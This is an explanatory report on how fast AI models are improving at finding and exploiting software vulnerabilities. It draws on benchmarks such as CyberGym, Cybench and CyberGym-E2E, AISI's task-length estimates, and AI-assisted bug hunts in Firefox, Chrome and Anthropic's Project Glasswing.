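Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the benchmark CyberGym from 1,507 memory flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found in 188 open-source projects. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI agent the code as it was just before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and the agent has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The input must crash the old code but not the repaired code, so a crash with some other cause doesn't count.

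The description gives the rough nature and location of the flaw, so a high score mainly shows that a model can prove a flaw exists after someone else has found it. When the team withheld the descriptions, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 9 per cent to 3.5 per cent.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is further from ordinary bug-finding. It collects 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four hacking competitions and measures each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Without extra guidance, the models of 2024 solved only tasks that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less.

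*Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas et al.) says that Claude's success rate doubled in six months on Cybench and in four months on CyberGym. According to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9 per cent of Cybench tasks in February 2025 with ten attempts at each, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 per cent that autumn with the same number of attempts. On CyberGym, Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9 per cent with one attempt per task, and Anthropic initially reported a score of 67 per cent for Opus 4.6.

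| Reported | Model | CyberGym score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 50% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67%, later revised to 74% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% |

The research group Epoch AI reports the revised score for Opus 4.6 in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. The security company TrendAI reports the August scores in *Ranked First on CyberGym*.

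These scores depend on the budget as well as the model. Sonnet 4.5 had a limit of $2 per task, and if Opus 4.6 had a higher one, part of the doubling came from extra spending. When Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 thirty attempts at each task, for about $45, it solved 66.7 per cent, which is about the same as Opus 4.6's first reported score.

Repeated attempts made an even bigger difference to finding new flaws. In a single attempt, Sonnet 4 found a previously unknown flaw in about 2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 5 per cent. With 30 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found one in more than 33 per cent of projects. The extra attempts raised the rate more than sixfold, compared with about two and a half times for the change of model.

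### Scores near the ceiling

Benchmark scores rise more slowly near the top even if models keep improving just as fast, because a success rate of 67 per cent can't double again. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, about nine points above Opus 4.6's revised 74 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that about 5 per cent of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so the highest realistic score is about 95 per cent. Opus 4.6 was 21 points short of that and Mythos Preview 12, so the newer model failed on about 43 per cent fewer of the solvable tasks.

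The true ceiling may be lower still. Epoch AI thinks the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic found that leading models crash the program at least 95 per cent of the time if any flaw is allowed. The security company depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* also attributes some failures to mismatches between the description, the patch and the official answer. It concludes that the difference between scores of 90 and 95 per cent may be a poor measure of real ability.

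Companies can also raise their scores by improving the scaffold. In depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, an agent with a better scaffold scored about 53 per cent, whereas earlier tests had suggested that the best models of the time could reach only about 28 per cent. Anthropic then released Opus 4.5, which reached about 50 per cent. In August 2026, TrendAI reported 97 per cent, using the already outdated Opus 4.6 as its main model alongside six others. About 30 per cent of its proofs used no language model.

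TrendAI concludes that a better system helps far more than a better model. Its score is weak evidence for that, because TrendAI developed the system over 60 rounds and the system stores what worked on earlier tasks. The system might do much worse on code it hasn't worked on before. Still, the result shows that a leaderboard can't measure progress in models if each entry uses a different scaffold.

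Models reached the maximum score on Cybench earlier. An online summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *Cybench*, gives Opus 4.5 a score of 89 per cent and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview 100 per cent on the 35 tasks that Anthropic uses. The test therefore can't measure the difference in hacking ability between the last two models.

### What contamination does

The flaws in the CyberGym benchmark are old and their fixes are public, so a newer model might score higher simply because its training data contains more about them.

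Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model's success rate on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9 per cent of the earlier flaws and 12.5 per cent of the later ones. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This result is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 solved just eight of the later flaws, and with so few the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

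This check no longer works on CyberGym for recent models. The newest software flaw in the benchmark dates from April 2025, and Opus 4.5's training data runs to May 2025, so the model could have seen every flaw in the set.

### Finding flaws without a description

In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) removed the description and added newer flaws. The agent receives a project's code, typically more than 600,000 lines, and must find a flaw, write an input that proves it, and repair it without breaking the developers' tests. Any flaw that triggers a sanitizer error counts. The task is close to the one Anthropic gave Claude in its February search, except that the code is an old version with at least one flaw that fuzzers later found.

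Each agent had 90 minutes and $10 per task, apart from the runs in the second row, which had no spending limit.

| Earlier model | Success rate | Later model | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no spending limit | 34.1% | Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 20.7% | GPT-5.4 | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% |

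The team tested the earlier models on 615 tasks and the later ones on an expanded set of 920. The expanded set might have been easier on average, but that could explain only part of the rise. Even if Opus 4.6 solved all 305 new tasks in the run without a spending limit, it must also have solved at least 44 per cent of the original 615, compared with 34 per cent for Opus 4.5. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 solved at least 49 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex.

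Memorisation is unlikely to explain Opus 4.5's results, because the model did about equally well on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 21.7 to 13.0 per cent on such flaws, but the drop could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues do not report this check for the later models.

The improvement was mostly in finding flaws. When the team gave the agents a working proof and asked only for a patch, Opus 4.5 succeeded 82 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Better flaw-finding also accounted for most of the progress between the two rounds of DARPA's contest.

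The spending limit affected success rates almost as much as the choice of model. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 per cent of tasks with a $2 limit, 11 per cent with $5, 19 per cent with $10 and 34 per cent with no limit. Its rate with no limit was nearly as high as Opus 4.6's with a $10 limit.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment on current software that helps in judging the 500. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the same 431 OSS-Fuzz projects with the same scaffold. GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days, and the newer GPT-5 found 22, about three times as many. Without duplicates, the two models found 25.

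Anthropic's researchers, who also searched mostly OSS-Fuzz projects, found at least 20 times as many. But they made about 20 attempts at each entry point, while Wang and colleagues appear to have made one with each model. If repeated attempts had helped GPT-5 about as much as they helped Sonnet 4.5, its 22 findings would have become roughly 130. Anthropic's total would then be about four times as high, and that gap would be due to both Opus 4.6 and any difference in the number of projects searched. This estimate is very rough, and it might understate the gap because Anthropic counted only flaws it considered high-severity.

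### An independent estimate of the pace

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures progress by the length of hacking task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. A task's length is the estimated time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a length of 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5.

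In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At the slower rate, 16 minutes would become about 45 minutes after a year, and at the faster rate just over an hour and a half. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did better than either trend predicted. AISI describes the jumps in performance as among the largest it has seen since it began testing. It can't say how large they are, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the models can do.

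AISI's tasks require a model to exploit weaknesses as well as find them, and exploitation seems to have improved more suddenly. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models had two hours to turn each of 898 known flaws into a working attack. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and Mythos Preview on 157. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months.

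Epoch AI was unsure how big an advance Mythos Preview was in finding flaws, because it knew of no suitable benchmark on which models still had room to improve. CyberGym-E2E partly fills that gap, but Shi and colleagues' results on it do not include Mythos Preview.

Newer models have continued to improve. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 matches or outperforms Mythos 5 across the company's internal cybersecurity tests, and does substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the ones it reports, including one based on OSS-Fuzz. In May 2026, Mythos Preview achieved full control for 21 of 41 flaws on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent for the later model it describes, so ExploitBench, too, can no longer measure further improvement.

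### Firefox: from 22 flaws to 271

Firefox is the closest thing to a real-world repeat of the same search. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities there early in 2026, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high-severity. That is about 12 times as many vulnerabilities overall and 13 times as many high-severity ones.

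Several other things changed between the two searches. Anthropic's researchers ran the first one over two weeks. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers later built their own scaffold on top of their fuzzing system, so that many machines could search at once, each looking for flaws in a particular file. They improved the scaffold with help from the developers fixing the bugs, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla credits both the better models and its own "dramatically improved" techniques for using them.

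Mozilla first ran this scaffold with Opus 4.6 and says it found an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities, but it didn't publish the number. Comparing how many each model found in the same files, with the same scaffold and budget, would show how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla as saying it used "an early version" of that model.

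The fixes that Mozilla shipped in April suggest that extra effort played a part:

| Source of the security bugs fixed in April 2026 | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same scaffold | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

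In 2025 Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month from all sources. In April 2026, fuzzing and other older techniques alone produced more than that, so Mozilla was apparently searching harder or fixing bugs faster across all methods, not only with AI. But Mythos Preview accounted for almost three quarters of April's total. Some of the bugs found with AI were 15 or 20 years old and had been missed by extensive fuzzing, so more effort with the older tools probably would not have been enough to find them.

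Comparing only CVE counts would make the newer model appear to have found far fewer flaws. The 22 flaws from the first search had separate CVEs, while Mozilla grouped the 271 with other bugs its staff had found, 316 in all, under three CVEs.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May:

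| Stage | Count |
| --- | --- |
| All candidates | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model estimated to be high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates assessed, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 |
| Judged to be real flaws | 1,587, or 90.6% of those assessed |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094, or 62.4% of those assessed |

Anthropic applies the 62.4 per cent confirmation rate to all 6,202 candidates and expects nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. This assumes reviewers would confirm the candidates not yet reviewed at the same rate. If they confirmed only 40 per cent of those, the total would be about 2,900.

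The Next Web reported 1,726 confirmed flaws, but Anthropic counted 1,587, of which 69 per cent kept their high or critical rating. If the same share of Opus 4.6's 500 flaws, which people had already validated, kept theirs, the total would be about 345, rather than the 320 estimated earlier.

The 1,094 confirmed flaws are a little over twice the 500, and the projected 3,900 are almost eight times as many. Neither ratio measures the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic may have searched many more projects the second time, and six outside firms helped check the findings.

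After one month, Anthropic's partners in the project, about 50 in all, had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Epoch AI points out that the project included up to $100 million in credits for using the models. The partners might have found many of the same flaws using an older model with as much free computing.

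Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, for two reasons. AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a million lines of code. Mythos Preview also found only one vulnerability in curl, after other AI tools had already searched it. Fewer false alarms and better severity judgements would still save a lot of expert time, which is now scarcer than candidate vulnerabilities.

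### Chrome and the rise in CVEs

The increase extended beyond Anthropic's models. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. The average rose at least elevenfold, from fewer than 47 per version to 536.

Google gives much of the credit to AI. Early in 2026 its Chrome team built a scaffold that used Gemini to search the browser's code for bugs, and one it found was more than 13 years old. The team later added support for other models and began running the search repeatedly. Language models now also write candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities. Google does not say how many of the 1,072 bugs AI found, and faster fixing of bugs already reported could have raised the total.

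More people were also looking for bugs. By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports from outsiders that year than in all of 2025. Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until April, so if AI caused the increase, it was mostly through models that people could already use. However, a report isn't a confirmed flaw. Google has since changed its reward rules to favour bugs that its own tools don't find.

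Public records show a similar rise across the industry. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Mozilla and Linux. The June 2026 count was more than 3.5 times that of the busiest month before the Mythos Preview announcement. Epoch AI thinks that easier discovery almost certainly caused some of the increase and that growing interest in bug-hunting may also have contributed.

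Changes in reporting could raise or lower these counts. Mozilla groups bugs, so its CVE count is much lower than its number of flaws. But Mozilla says that some browser makers assign no CVEs to flaws their own staff find, and a company that started assigning them would add to the count without finding anything new. The tests with fixed tasks don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the models themselves improved.

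A backlog of old flaws probably explains much of the rise in Chrome fixes. Google's AI tools check every proposed change to the browser, and in May they stopped more than 20 new vulnerabilities from reaching users. Even if the tools missed several times that many, developers were adding far fewer flaws than the hundreds Google was fixing in each version, so most of the fixes must have been for older code. Better models made these flaws easier to find, but Google can fix each one only once. If the backlog is the main cause, fixes should fall sharply once the tools have worked through the old code, even if the models keep improving.
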